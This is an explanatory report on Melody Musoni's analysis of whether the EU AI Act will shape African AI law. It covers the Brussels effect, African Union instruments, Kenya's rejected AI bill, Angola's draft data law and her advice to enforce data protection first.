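# Melody Musoni on the EU AI Act and African AI regulation

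## Who is Melody Musoni, and what are the AI Act and the Brussels effect?

Melody Musoni is a lawyer and digital policy specialist at the European Centre for Development Policy Management (ECDPM), a think tank in the Netherlands that works on relations between Africa and Europe. Since 2023 she has written and spoken about how African governments should regulate artificial intelligence and how they can use the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, which entered into force in August 2024. EU rules on personal data have already influenced African law. Musoni's work bears on whether the AI Act will do the same and whether Africans should want it to.

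Musoni came to AI from data protection. Her ECDPM staff biography, *Melody Musoni*, lists two law degrees from the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, a doctorate on cybercrime and cloud computing law, and about a decade in legal practice and academia. Before joining ECDPM, she advised the Secretariat of the Southern African Development Community (SADC), a bloc of sixteen states, on data protection. She also founded AIfrica Conversations, which her PrivCon Nigeria conference biography, also titled *Melody Musoni*, describes as an initiative that brings African voices together on AI and its regulation.

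ECDPM had 44 employees at the end of 2025 and calls itself an independent "think and do tank" in its *Annual Report 2025*. Most of its money is European. According to ECDPM's figures, nine European governments supplied €5.06 million of its €8.59 million in funding that year. The Dutch foreign ministry gave €2.99 million, more than a third of the total. Budget lines under the European Commission's name add about €1.05 million, and the African Union's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, contributed about €187,000. ECDPM says its funding leaves it free to set its own agenda, but the sources are still relevant when one of its staff advises African governments about an EU law.

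### Her texts on AI regulation

Musoni's public record on this subject is small. It consists of three written pieces, an interview, a panel and a podcast:

- 2023: ECDPM's *Looking into the crystal ball*, a commentary she wrote alone, in which she advises African countries to put data protection ahead of AI-specific laws.
- January 2024: Musoni's *Envisioning Africa's AI governance landscape in 2024*, ECDPM's Briefing Note 177, also hers alone. She sets out seven developments to expect that year, among them influence from Brussels.
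- Undated, mid-2023 or later: the Global Economic Governance Programme's *Melody Musoni*, an interview for a University of Oxford series. Her subject is digital sovereignty, meaning a state's control over the data and digital infrastructure on its territory. She discusses EU data law but not the AI Act.
- December 2024: IGF's *WS82 A Global South perspective on AI governance*, a panel at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the United Nations' yearly meeting on internet policy. She moderated it with the lawyer Sabine Witting.
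- October 2025: ECDPM's *AI in Africa*, a podcast in which her colleague Chloe Teevan interviews her, mostly about farming, health and education. ECDPM's written summary has nothing on the AI Act.
- January 2026: Musoni and Mabika's *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules*, a commentary with Verengai Mabika and the only co-written piece of the six.

Some of these dates are inferences, because neither the Oxford interview nor the commentary with Mabika has a date on its page. The interview mentions fifteen ratifications of an African Union treaty, a number the treaty reached only in 2023. The commentary discusses a summit of November 2025 and looks back on 2025 as a whole. ECDPM's newsletter, the *Weekly Compass*, listed Africa-Europe cooperation on AI governance among the topics of its 22 January 2026 issue, so the commentary was online by then, and perhaps a few weeks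 earlier.

The panel needs more care than the other sources. Its text is live captioning, which the forum's organisers warn readers not to treat as an authoritative record. The software turned "AI" into "Iowa" in several places and the Malabo Convention into the "Malibu Convention". It also produced "EU data policy framework" where the speaker evidently meant the African Union's. Musoni was moderating, so most of what she said was questions. She gave her own views at only a few points, chiefly in reply to an audience member near the end. Gianclaudio Malgieri, a law professor, made the substantial statements about the AI Act, and Lufuno Tshikalange, a South African specialist in cyber law, made those about African policy.

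The commentary with Mabika poses a smaller attribution problem, since it doesn't separate her views from his. In it, they tell the EU to "stop being one-sided" and to engage more deeply with African priorities, which suggests that European funding has not made her a spokeswoman for the EU.

### The AI Act

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates uses of AI according to the harm they could do. The European Commission usually presents it as a four-tier pyramid.

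| Tier | What the Act requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | A ban | Social scoring, where an authority or company rates people on their behaviour and then treats them badly in unrelated matters |
| High risk | Strict duties, including risk management, documentation and human oversight | Software that ranks job applicants |
| Limited risk | Disclosure | A chatbot, whose users must know that they are dealing with a machine |
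| Minimal risk | No new duties | A spam filter |

The Act classifies AI systems mainly by their use, and much less by their technology. Its high-risk list leaves out face recognition that unlocks its owner's phone but includes systems that identify strangers in a crowd from a distance. The Act forbids police from using these systems live in public places, except for a few purposes such as searching for a missing person. General-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, are outside the risk pyramid and have their own chapter, with extra safety duties for the most powerful ones.

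The Act assigns duties by role, and the two main roles are provider and deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, for money or for free. A deployer uses an AI system in a professional capacity. Suppose a start-up in Nairobi sells credit-scoring software to a bank in Lisbon. The start-up is the provider, and the Act applies to it even though it is in Kenya, because it sells into the EU. The bank is the deployer, and the loan applicant is neither.

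Credit scoring is a high-risk use, so before selling the system the start-up has to manage risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation and put the system through a conformity assessment. The bank has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system and, before first use, carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, a study of how the system could affect people's rights. If the bank puts its own name on the software or alters it substantially, it also takes on the provider's duties.

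Musoni's January 2024 note cites the Commission's proposal of April 2021 because the final text did not yet exist. It therefore uses the term "users" where the Act now has "deployers". Legislators later added the chapter on general-purpose models and the impact assessment. The duties were always going to start in stages, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying many of them in a package known as the digital omnibus.

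At the IGF panel, Malgieri used the AI Act's history to explain why a law about rights is built around risk. The Act began as a product safety law, like other rules for goods sold in the single market. During more than three years of negotiation, the European Parliament and the member states added fundamental rights to it, but the product safety framework remained. In his account, the Act protects rights but is not a tool that individuals can use themselves. He saw its main merit in the list of bans, where legislators made political choices that they could have left to companies.

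He also acknowledged a weakness in the risk-based approach. Risk is an idea from business management, where people measure and control it, but there is no agreed unit for a loss of privacy. If regulators count only harm they can quantify, such as damage to health or property, they leave out much of what human rights law protects. Jenny Domino, who spoke on the same panel about Asia, reported a similar complaint from human rights groups, that attention to risk tends to eclipse attention to rights. A government that adopts the four tiers faces the same difficulty, because it still has to decide which harms put a use in which tier, and the EU's answers reflect European politics and case law.

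People often confuse the Act with the Council of Europe's convention on AI, and Musoni asked Malgieri to explain the difference. The Council of Europe is separate from the EU and larger. Its convention is a treaty that countries outside Europe can join, and it has no list of banned practices. Malgieri said the convention covers the public sector and lets states choose whether to extend it to private companies.

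### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU's borders through the pull of its market. As Network Law Review's *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* points out, her theory was first meant to explain why businesses so often comply with EU requirements, and governments came into it later.

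In its *de facto* form, the effect needs no foreign legislation. A company that wants European customers has to meet European standards, and if running two versions of a product costs more than running one, it applies the strict version everywhere. Microsoft did roughly this in 2018, when it extended the main rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, to its consumers worldwide. Bradford names five conditions: a large market, regulators able to enforce the rules, strict standards, consumers who cannot easily move elsewhere, and a product that is expensive to split into regional versions. It is doubtful that AI meets the last condition, because a developer may train one model for the whole world and still do the EU's paperwork, or switch off a feature, for European customers only.

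The *de jure* form arises when other governments write similar rules into their own law. In Bradford's account, companies drive this form too, because an exporter that already bears the cost of EU compliance has reason to lobby for the same rules at home, so that its local competitors bear it as well. Musoni's January 2024 note contains a version of this argument about African AI companies and multinationals. At the panel, Malgieri gave the example of Brazil, whose data protection law resembles the GDPR and whose senate had just passed an AI bill that, in his view, closely reflects the AI Act.

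Similar wording alone does not prove a Brussels effect in Bradford's sense, though. A ministry may copy an EU text because it is the only complete model available, or because a donor's consultant drafted the bill. Countries had a further, legal incentive to follow the GDPR. The Commission can declare a country's data protection "adequate", which allows personal data to flow there from the EU without extra safeguards. The AI Act has no equivalent provision. Anyone who wants to show that the Act shaped an African law has to find out what the drafters borrowed and why they borrowed it.

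The Brussels effect can also undermine local law. Musoni and Mabika complain of European companies in Africa that put GDPR compliance ahead of domestic data protection laws and so bypass the authority of the states they operate in. Few African regulators would welcome this kind of *de facto* influence, even where the European standard is stricter.

Some scholars doubt that the export of rules is the right way to describe the AI Act's influence. In *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, Crum (2025) contrasts this view with experimentalist governance, in which the AI Act is one approach among several and regulators around the world cooperate and adjust in an open-ended way. Musoni and Mabika's call for Africa and Europe to "co-create" a framework is closer to that idea than to Bradford's.

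### The African Union's instruments

Musoni regularly compares the EU's law with three documents of the African Union (AU), which has 55 member states. Only one of the documents is binding, and it is not about AI.

The Malabo Convention is the AU's treaty on cyber security and personal data protection. AU leaders adopted it in 2014, and it entered into force in June 2023, after receiving the fifteen ratifications it needed. It binds only the states that have ratified it. Musoni values it because it covers automated processing of personal data, which includes much of what AI systems do to people, such as a lender's model turning down applicants with no human involved. But the treaty depends on national laws and regulators to give it effect. Musoni counted 18 African countries without a data protection law in ECDPM's 2023 commentary and 15 in her January 2024 note. At the end of 2024, Tshikalange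 told the panel that states had yet to implement the convention.

The treaty itself shows some European influence. Carnegie Endowment's *Harnessing Europe's Narrative Power to Shape the Digital Future* (2024) lists the African Union among those inspired by the EU's model of data governance. The GDPR made Europe's influence on African digital rules well known, but the AU adopted its convention two years before the EU adopted the GDPR, so any borrowing must have been from older European law, such as the 1995 data protection directive.

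The AU Data Policy Framework of 2022 is non-binding guidance that gives member states common principles for their national data policies. In the Global Economic Governance Programme's interview, Musoni approves of how it upholds African sovereignty over data while cautioning against strict requirements to store that data locally. She adds that the EU worked with the AU to develop it.

The Continental AI Strategy is not binding either. AU ministers endorsed it in July 2024, five months later than Musoni had expected in her January note, which she wrote before the text was public. In that note, she hoped governments would use it as a blueprint for their own strategies. Tshikalange described the strategy to the panel as flexible and risk-based. Its drafters had learned from the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but they meant it to address African problems, especially inequality,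 poverty and unemployment.

An EU regulation applies directly in all 27 member states, without national parliaments having to pass it. The African Union has no comparable power over AI. Its continental strategy becomes law only where a national legislature acts on it, so any influence the AI Act has on African law will have to come country by country.

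## Does Musoni expect the AI Act to shape African law, and has it?

In January 2024 Musoni thought African governments would probably come under pressure to copy the AI Act, though she left open how much of it they would copy. Kenya has since produced a bill with clear European features, but a Senate committee rejected it in October 2026.

### The forecast

Musoni calls a repeat of the GDPR's Brussels effect "probable", in a forecast that takes up one paragraph of her briefing note. She reasons that the Act reaches companies outside the EU, so African companies will have to obey it if they target European customers or if their systems produce output used in the EU. These companies, along with multinationals, may then lobby African governments for laws that "mirror" the Act, so that they can work in both markets more easily. She says it "remains to be seen" whether governments will borrow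 the Act's text, and how much of it.

Unlike Bradford's exporters, who lobby to burden their local competitors, these companies want to avoid two different sets of rules. But a company in a country with no AI law has only the EU's rules to follow, and a domestic copy of them would give it a second regulator. Musoni's argument is stronger once a government has decided to legislate, because an exporter would then want the new law to resemble the EU's.

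Musoni also saw pressure within Africa to legislate. Governments were already dealing with the effects of unregulated AI on cybersecurity, national security and democracy, and nearly twenty African countries had elections due in 2024. She expected fear of disinformation to push governments towards rules on AI in elections. An African country could therefore pass an AI law for domestic reasons and still borrow from the EU because its drafters needed a model.

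### Which African companies the Act binds

The legal part of the forecast is sound. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text, shows that Article 2 applies the Act to companies outside the EU in two cases. It covers providers that put an AI system on the EU market or into service there, wherever they are based, and providers and deployers in other countries "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

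For example, the Act does not apply to a company in Nairobi that scores Kenyan borrowers for Kenyan lenders, even though credit scoring is on the EU's high-risk list. The company sells nothing in the EU and nobody there uses its scores, so Kenyan law governs the product.

Suppose the same company builds software that ranks job applicants and sells it to an employer in Rotterdam. It becomes a provider under the Act, and because recruitment is a high-risk use, it takes on all the duties for high-risk systems and must also appoint a representative in the EU. The Act would still apply if the company kept the software in Nairobi and emailed the employer a ranked list, because the employer would be using the output in the Netherlands.

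The duties apply only to the hiring tool. The company can build that tool to European standards and leave its credit scoring as it is. It has little reason to ask Kenya's parliament for an EU-style law, which would add costs to the credit-scoring business. A company that sells one product in both markets has more reason to ask for one. Musoni's lobbying argument depends heavily on how many African companies sell AI in Europe, but she gives no estimate of that number.

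### The GDPR precedent

Her confidence came largely from data protection, where European influence on African law is easy to find. In *Is the Brussels Effect Creating a New Legal Order*, Boshe and Goberna Caride count 42 of 54 African countries with a comprehensive data protection law or a bill in May 2023, though they name only 38. Some of these laws are older than the GDPR, so a better measure of European influence is the number of countries that had revised their older laws to match the GDPR or were doing so. There were about eight, including Mauritius, Senegal, Benin and Morocco.

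Some of these governments were open about their reasons. Mauritius's data protection office reported that the country had amended its 2004 law partly to comply with the GDPR "in a timely way", and worried that falling short would harm the country's reputation. Nigeria went further with an implementing framework that gave the GDPR and European judgments on it "persuasive effect" where Nigeria's own data protection rules had a gap.

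Boshe and Goberna Caride describe a 2018 lawsuit brought by the Bloggers Association of Kenya, in which one party argued that the GDPR applied to any enterprise doing business with Europe and that Kenyans were exposed if they failed to protect European data. Kenya passed its Data Protection Act the following year. The Act closely resembles the GDPR in structure and contents, and a Kenyan court later noted that the Act had adopted the European definition of personal data.

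Musoni described the same pressure at the IGF panel in December 2024, saying that most African countries had felt pushed to adopt a similar framework so they could do business with the EU. She said this while asking Malgieri a question and offered no evidence, but the Mauritian and Kenyan records fit her description.

In early 2026, Musoni and Mabika complained about companies that put the GDPR first, but they named no company and cited no case, so it is hard to tell how common the practice is. If they are right, an African country can model its law on Europe's and its regulators may still find that European companies give priority to the European one.

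### Why the AI Act may spread less

Musoni asked Malgieri whether the AI Act would have the same effect as the GDPR. Malgieri expected it to be harder to export. He said the GDPR rests on fairly technical principles that other countries can copy without much difficulty, whereas the AI Act reflects political choices and a European understanding of fundamental rights. Its drafters had Chinese examples in mind when they wrote at least one of the bans. He also warned of "legal colonialism" and said Europe should not dictate other countries' legal agendas, though he would welcome their choosing to copy rules that protect people. He did not rule out a Brussels effect, and thought Brazil's bill might be an early case.

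Malgieri mentioned adequacy decisions only in passing, but their absence from the AI Act may be the most important difference. If Kenya enacted the Act word for word, the Nairobi company would still have to put its hiring tool through the EU's procedure before selling it in Rotterdam. A separate trade agreement could let approved bodies in Kenya do some of the testing, but copying the law alone would not.

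Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, examine each of Bradford's conditions and predict a limited effect. They expect it to be strongest for high-risk systems and large general-purpose models. The bans will not spread through the market, because a company can keep selling a system the EU forbids wherever it remains legal. Systems built to order, such as those for public authorities, already differ from customer to customer, so a European version costs little extra. But few companies can afford to train general-purpose models, many smaller companies build on them, and a separate model for Europe may cost more than it saves.

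This form of influence could matter more for Africa than legislation. Musoni points out that much of the AI Africans use comes from abroad. A change that a developer makes to its model for the European market may therefore reach users in Lagos without any Nigerian law requiring it, although the Act would give those users no legal protection.

Almada and Radu think harm from governments copying the Act is less likely than harm from companies following it worldwide. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the Act mainly on its power over the single market and used the methods of product safety law. Most other legislatures can write laws about rights directly, but many lack technical expertise. Some may respond with simpler rules that they can enforce, while others may leave the difficult decisions to the EU and copy its text.

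Almada and Radu warn that in that second case, a country would also import the Act's weakness on harms that are hard to measure, and a company that has passed the European tests may appear to have done enough. This complicates Musoni's forecast, because she recommends the Act as a reference for African drafters and describes its approach as "human rights-centred".

Crum, writing in August 2025, makes a similar prediction for different reasons. He argues that EU privacy rules could build on well-established law, whereas regulators everywhere are still unsure what they are dealing with in AI and which rules work. He also finds the Act largely procedural and open-ended, and so poorly suited to be a finished world standard. He expects regulators to watch one another and copy selectively. Other scholars in his survey range from Siegmann and Anderljung, who in 2022 were confident that the Act would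 have wide influence, to Pagallo, who doubts it because the text is ambiguous and the technology moves quickly. Nearly all of these claims are predictions, and Crum himself thought it too early to measure the Act's effect on other countries.

### The digital omnibus

By early 2026, Musoni and Mabika thought the digital omnibus had raised doubts about whether the Act was practical, and so about its usefulness to African countries hoping to learn from it. They wrote that the omnibus "postponed" large parts of the Act, but it was then still a Commission proposal, and the postponement became law half a year later.

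The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June, having already agreed the text with the member states, and the Council then gave final approval. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the part on AI became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and entered into force on 27 July. The main high-risk duties would otherwise have started on 2 August. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which carries the Council's announcement, gives the new dates.

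| Part of the AI Act | Date |
|---|---|
| Original list of bans | In force since February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 |
| New ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | December 2026 |
| National regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision | Deadline of 2 August 2027 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
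| High-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2028 |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment among the stand-alone fields, so the December 2027 date applies to the Nairobi company's hiring tool.

The EU has kept the high-risk system and added a ban, so it has not abandoned its model. But an African ministry that copies the high-risk chapter now is adopting rules that no European regulator has yet enforced. It can't find out what a conformity assessment costs a small company, or whether the process catches bad systems. So Musoni and Mabika's doubt has held up, even though they described the postponement as settled before it was.

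### Kenya's bill

Musoni's note placed Kenya among the countries in "serious discussions" about AI policy. Two years later, Kenya had an Artificial Intelligence Bill, sponsored by Senator Karen Nyamu. It was published on 19 February 2026 and had its first reading on 2 April, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026). Nyarangi (2026) writes in *Karen Nyamu sponsors bill to regulate use of AI* that the bill was meant to fill gaps in existing laws and bring Kenya into line with global standards.

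Capital FM Kenya's *From AI Ethics Slogans to Auditable Systems* (2026) describes the bill as partly modelled on the AI Act, with most new duties falling on high-risk systems in fields such as finance, health care and public administration. Oraro's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a clause-by-clause commentary, shows that the bill also borrows definitions from the Act. Ngugi's *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (2026) sets out the bill's institutions and penalties, which look much less European.

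| | AI Act | Kenya's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | Bans, high-risk duties and disclosure duties, which the Commission presents as four tiers | Four tiers, from minimal to unacceptable |
| Deployer | Whoever uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional use | Whoever is responsible for putting a system into use, with the same exception |
| Generative AI | No separate definition, but rules for general-purpose models | Its own definition, covering systems that make text, images, audio or video |
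| Supervision | Authorities chosen by each member state, and the Commission's AI Office | A new AI Commissioner, an AI Authority and an Advisory Committee |
| Highest fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | 5 million Kenyan shillings (roughly $39,000) or a percentage of turnover |
| Prison | None in the Act itself | Up to two years |

The risk tiers and the exception for private users are good evidence of borrowing, because Kenyan drafters are unlikely to have arrived at both independently. The four tiers also suggest that the drafters worked partly from the European Commission's risk pyramid, since the Act's articles don't set out four named levels.

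Other parts of the bill look domestic. Kenya already has a Data Protection Commissioner, and an AI Commissioner who could register systems, investigate complaints and carry out audits would be a natural counterpart. The criminal liability for harmful deepfakes (convincing fake images or recordings) fits Musoni's prediction that fear of disinformation would drive African legislation. The EU, by contrast, mostly requires people to label deepfakes, and its new ban covers only sexual material. Kenya's drafters seem to have combined the EU's way of sorting AI systems with their own institutions and punishments, which is closer to Crum's selective copying than to mirroring the Act.

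The bill has not become law. *The Artificial Intelligence Bill*, a tracking page run by the Kenyan parliamentary monitoring group Mzalendo, lists it at second reading with no recorded vote. The Senate's committee on information and communication technology rejected it in October 2026. Ngugi reports that the committee thought the penalties too harsh and the compliance duties too heavy for a young industry, and feared that the bill would drive local developers out of the market. Many of these developers are start-ups that adapt open-source tools for farming, health care or lending and have little money for lawyers. On 4 December, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* that the committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill and that AI legislation wait for a national policy.

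The committee's objections don't amount to a rejection of the EU's approach. Prison terms were a Kenyan addition, and a bill with the same risk tiers and milder penalties might have done better. But the committee also objected to the cost of compliance, which the AI Act imposes too. The GDPR had given Kenya a commercial reason to accept such costs in 2019, but there was no similar reason to accept them for the AI bill.

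### Other countries, and the lobbying that Musoni expected

Musoni also listed Ethiopia among the countries in serious discussions, and it too has drafted an AI bill. South Africa, which she expected to "lead the pack" on AI strategy, has produced only a draft policy. Tshikalange told the IGF panel in 2024 that she didn't see the country "cutting and pasting" the AI Act, though she thought the EU had set an example worth studying. Musoni was right that more African governments would move towards AI rules, but that alone does not show European influence, since she had given domestic reasons for the same trend.

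Her lobbying argument has less support. The Kenyan bill's stated aims were to protect the public and fill gaps in the law. Its visible borrowing can be explained without corporate pressure, because a drafter looking for a model in 2026 would have found the AI Act first. The clearest example of what a multinational wants is evidence against her argument. In October 2026 the telecoms group Vodacom published a paper with the law firm Bowmans asking for AI rules shaped to African conditions, whereas Musoni had expected such companies to ask for laws that mirror the EU's.

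Vodacom is an imperfect test, however. Its majority owner, Vodafone, does business in Europe, but Vodacom's own customers are in Africa, so an African law copied from the AI Act would add to its costs without making exports easier. The companies with the strongest motive to lobby as Musoni predicted are those that sell the same high-risk system in both Europe and Africa, and they won't have to meet the EU's high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

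## Does EU-style regulation suit African conditions, and what should come first?

In ECDPM's 2023 commentary, Musoni advised African governments to enforce data protection law before adopting an AI law, because data protection law already covers much of what AI systems do with people's information. She has little objection to the content of the EU's rules, but she is concerned that most African states don't yet have the institutions to apply them.

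### Why she would not start with an AI law

Fewer African countries lack a data protection law now than in January 2024, when Musoni counted 15. CIPIT's *Data Governance Across Africa* (2026), a dashboard from a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, lists 44 countries with such a law in April 2026 and seven without. That leaves three of the continent's 54 countries unaccounted for, so ten may lack a law. The digital rights group Paradigm Initiative named ten, plus Western Sahara, in a statement covered by Techeconomy's *Paradigm Initiative Calls Out African Countries Yet to Enact Data Protection Laws* (2026). Most are poor, including Sudan, Mozambique and the Democratic Republic of Congo.

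Enforcement is now the bigger gap. CIPIT counts 37 working data protection authorities, which leaves 17 countries without one. WeeTracker's *Africa Data Watchdogs Hand Down Fines, Prison Terms As Enforcement Ramps Up* (2026) gives slightly higher figures from the payments company Yellow Card, with 45 laws and 39 authorities.

Musoni wants regulators with "teeth", meaning enough money and independence to resist pressure from politicians and companies. She gave the Kenyan and South African regulators as examples. Even Kenya's had a hard start, and its outgoing commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, recalls in allAfrica's *Kassait* (2026) that some institutions asked her office, "Who are you?" Abdoulaye Tall, who chairs the law committee of Senegal's parliament, called for stronger data protection authorities across Africa in allAfrica's *Un parlementaire sénégalais plaide pour le renforcement des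 moyens des autorités* (2026).

AI laws would also be hard to enforce against foreign companies, which supply much of the AI Africans use but often have no office in the countries where people use it. At the IGF panel, Musoni gave the example of Meta, which has offices in South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria. Regulators in other African countries have no local branch to investigate or fine, and a new AI law would not change that. In her January 2024 note, Musoni suggested asking a company's home country for help, but admitted this would be difficult.

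She also thinks African governments are in too much of a hurry. She told the panel that the EU took more than three years to negotiate its Act, whereas in Africa there is "a push to regulate" without time for similar negotiations. She pointed out that other EU laws, including the GDPR, also apply to AI. By the time the AI Act entered into force, the EU had been regulating personal data for almost thirty years. A country that copies the Act today may have no working data protection authority to build on.

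### Her order of steps

Musoni has never set out a full programme in one place, but her texts of 2023 and 2024 and her remarks at the panel suggest this order:

1. Enforce data protection. Governments should pass the missing laws, fund independent regulators and set fines high enough that foreign companies don't see the country as a cheap place to test products.
2. Extend existing laws. Her example is criminal law on misinformation and hate speech, which could cover cases where someone uses AI.
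3. Test AI systems in regulatory sandboxes, so that regulators understand the technology before anyone drafts a law about it.
4. Pool expertise. Regulators struggle to match private salaries, so several countries could share the same AI specialists. At the panel, she also raised the idea of one regulatory board for the whole continent.
5. Write an AI law.

The order of the middle steps can change, since a regulator may need shared specialists before it can run a sandbox. But Musoni consistently puts existing data protection laws first, and she told the panel that governments should start with this "low-hanging fruit".

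Kenya had no AI law in 2023, but its authorities were still able to suspend Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that was offering Kenyans tokens worth about $49 to have their eyes scanned, pending an investigation. Future of Privacy Forum's *Africa's Data Protection Reforms*, a March 2026 study of seven countries, reports that a parliamentary inquiry then proposed making foreign companies prove they have registered locally before they can register to handle personal data. A Nigerian bill would make social media companies open offices in the country. Both proposals address the problem of companies with no local presence without requiring a continental regulator.

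The Nigerian bill also shows a risk in her second step, which is that a government that extends its criminal law to AI-made misinformation could use that law against critics. Civil society groups say the bill goes beyond the purpose of a data protection law, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that social media regulation in Nigeria is closely tied to state control of speech. Jenny Domino told the IGF panel that human rights groups had criticised "fake news" laws in several countries. Musoni suggested no safeguard against this risk at the panel.

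African regulators have barely begun to pool their resources. In February 2026 the member states of SADC, the southern African bloc that Musoni once advised, briefly discussed forming a group of data protection authorities, according to Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa* (2026). They wanted a stronger voice in international meetings, a much smaller step than sharing investigators. A continental board would be even harder to set up, because governments would have to give it powers over companies in their own territory.

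### How data protection law already governs AI

Most African data protection laws have a rule on automated decisions that closely follows Article 22 of the GDPR. Suppose a lender's software rejects a loan application and no employee looks at it. The rule generally gives people the right not to be subject to such a decision if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Where an exception allows the decision, the GDPR still lets the applicant ask for a human review and contest the result. Data protection law also applies before the decision, since the lender needs a lawful reason to collect the applicant's data.

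Regulators can already use these powers against AI systems. Senegal's regulator refused to let an employer record attendance with facial recognition and told it to find a less intrusive method. Uganda won its first criminal conviction under its data law in July 2025, when the director of a digital lender went to prison for using personal data without consent. Nigeria fined the pay-television company MultiChoice about $500,000 the same month, though a fine of that size would have little effect on a company as large as Meta.

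But the rule on automated decisions has large gaps. It usually covers only decisions made entirely by machine, so a lender may escape it by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. It also makes exceptions for contracts and consent, and someone who urgently needs a loan will probably consent.

Bias is even harder to catch through individual complaints. TechCabal's *Why African countries are using data protection laws as backdoor* cites a 2025 audit of ten credit-scoring algorithms in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa. At one Nigerian lender, the auditors found that women's approval rate was 23% lower, although women had the better repayment record. A rejected applicant could not discover this from her own file. The AI Act is meant to catch such problems earlier by requiring providers to check their data for bias before selling a system.

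Data protection duties also fall mainly on whoever handles the personal data, so the company that built the model and sold it to the lender may have no duties. Data protection law doesn't cover a system that uses no personal data, such as one that controls a power grid.

### Angola's draft law

Angola is trying to close some of these gaps within data protection law. In March 2025 its data protection agency opened a consultation on a draft law that would replace the 2011 one and includes a section on AI.

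| | Rule modelled on GDPR Article 22 | Angola's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions | Covers fully automated decisions | Covers semi-automated decisions too, but keeps exceptions for contracts and explicit consent |
| Credit scoring | No special rule | Lenders need consent to use credit data, and must explain the algorithm and its criteria |
| Bans | None specific to AI | Bans AI that compromises privacy, exploits vulnerable people or profiles them in a discriminatory way |
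| Duties of those involved in AI | General data protection duties | Must prevent discrimination, make systems explainable and tell users when a service uses AI |
| Data scraping | No separate offence | Prison or a fine for unauthorised copying of personal data |

A loan applicant in Luanda would be better off under this draft than under most African laws. A lender could no longer avoid the rule by adding an employee who approves everything. If the lender refused a loan because of a credit report, it would have to name the report's source and let the applicant see the report.

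Angola's draft data protection law supports Musoni's view that such laws can do more about AI. It also makes her distinction between data protection and AI law less clear, because it contains bans, duties for those involved in AI and special rules for credit scoring, which effectively make it an AI law. The Future of Privacy Forum compares the draft's treatment of credit scoring to the AI Act's. Angola may therefore adopt European ideas about AI without copying the Act. Its data protection agency will still need people who can check an algorithm.

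The other six countries are weaker evidence for TechCabal's conclusion from the study, that African governments are regulating AI through a "backdoor". Only Ghana's bill comes close to Angola's. It would require automated decisions to be explainable, open to challenge and subject to human oversight. Mauritius wants to attract outsourcing work from Europe, and Botswana and Seychelles mainly replaced laws that were incomplete or had never been applied. The Nigerian and Kenyan proposals are mostly about absent companies, app developers and enforcement procedures. Mercy King'Ori, who leads the Future of Privacy Forum's work in Africa, told TechCabal that the real difficulty was regulators' capacity and that most of these institutions were "still quite young".

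### What data rules may cost

Data protection may also reduce trade, especially for poor countries. In *The Brussels effect in Africa*, Ferracane, González and van der Marel (2025) studied trade between African countries in digital services such as computing and finance. They sorted national rules on sending personal data abroad into three models. The open model, which they associate with the United States, has no restrictions. The EU's conditional model allows transfers if, for example, the person consents or the receiving country has adequate protection. The control model, which they associate with China, may require local processing or government approval.

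They used a gravity model, a standard way to estimate what affects trade between pairs of countries. They compared digital with non-digital services and checked whether digital trade was higher or lower when both countries had the same type of rules. *The Brussels effect in Africa*, a 2024 draft by Ferracane, González Ugarte and van der Marel, covers 54 countries and gives the detailed results.

| What both countries have | Associated difference in digital services trade |
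|---|---|
| Open model | About 11% higher |
| EU-style conditional model | About 6% to 8% lower |
| Control model | No clear difference |
| Comprehensive data protection law | About 4% to 10% lower, depending on the calculation |

The negative result for data protection laws came mainly from pairs of low-income countries and pairs with different income levels. In the published version, Ferracane and colleagues estimate that open data flows across Africa could raise this trade by 10.3%, or about $125 million. The sum is small because African countries sell each other few digital services.

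These results are tentative because much of the African trade data is estimated, some of it with other gravity models. The researchers also could not rule out that something else about the countries with data protection laws explains their lower trade.

Even so, the study poses a problem for Musoni, because most of the countries where she wants data protection laws passed are poor ones, where the cost appears highest. She asks donors to support regulators, but small companies would need help with compliance too. She can reply that the study measures trade and leaves out what people gain from data protection. A country could also protect data at home while letting it move freely to its neighbours, as African governments have promised in a protocol to their continental free trade agreement. An EU-style AI law would add testing and paperwork to these costs, which supports her advice to leave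 such a law until later.

### Sandboxes for regulators and for exporters

Musoni first proposed sandboxes as a way for African regulators to learn. A company would test its AI system under supervision and within existing law, and the regulator would use the results when drafting new rules. In January 2024 she expected many sandboxes soon. Two years later, a privacy summit held by Nigeria's data protection authority still recommended that the country create them for emerging technologies.

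In their 2026 commentary, Musoni and Mabika proposed a different use for sandboxes, in which African companies could show that their systems comply with EU requirements, which would help them sell in Europe. The Nairobi company with the hiring tool could use one to test its software and prepare its documents before approaching the employer in Rotterdam.

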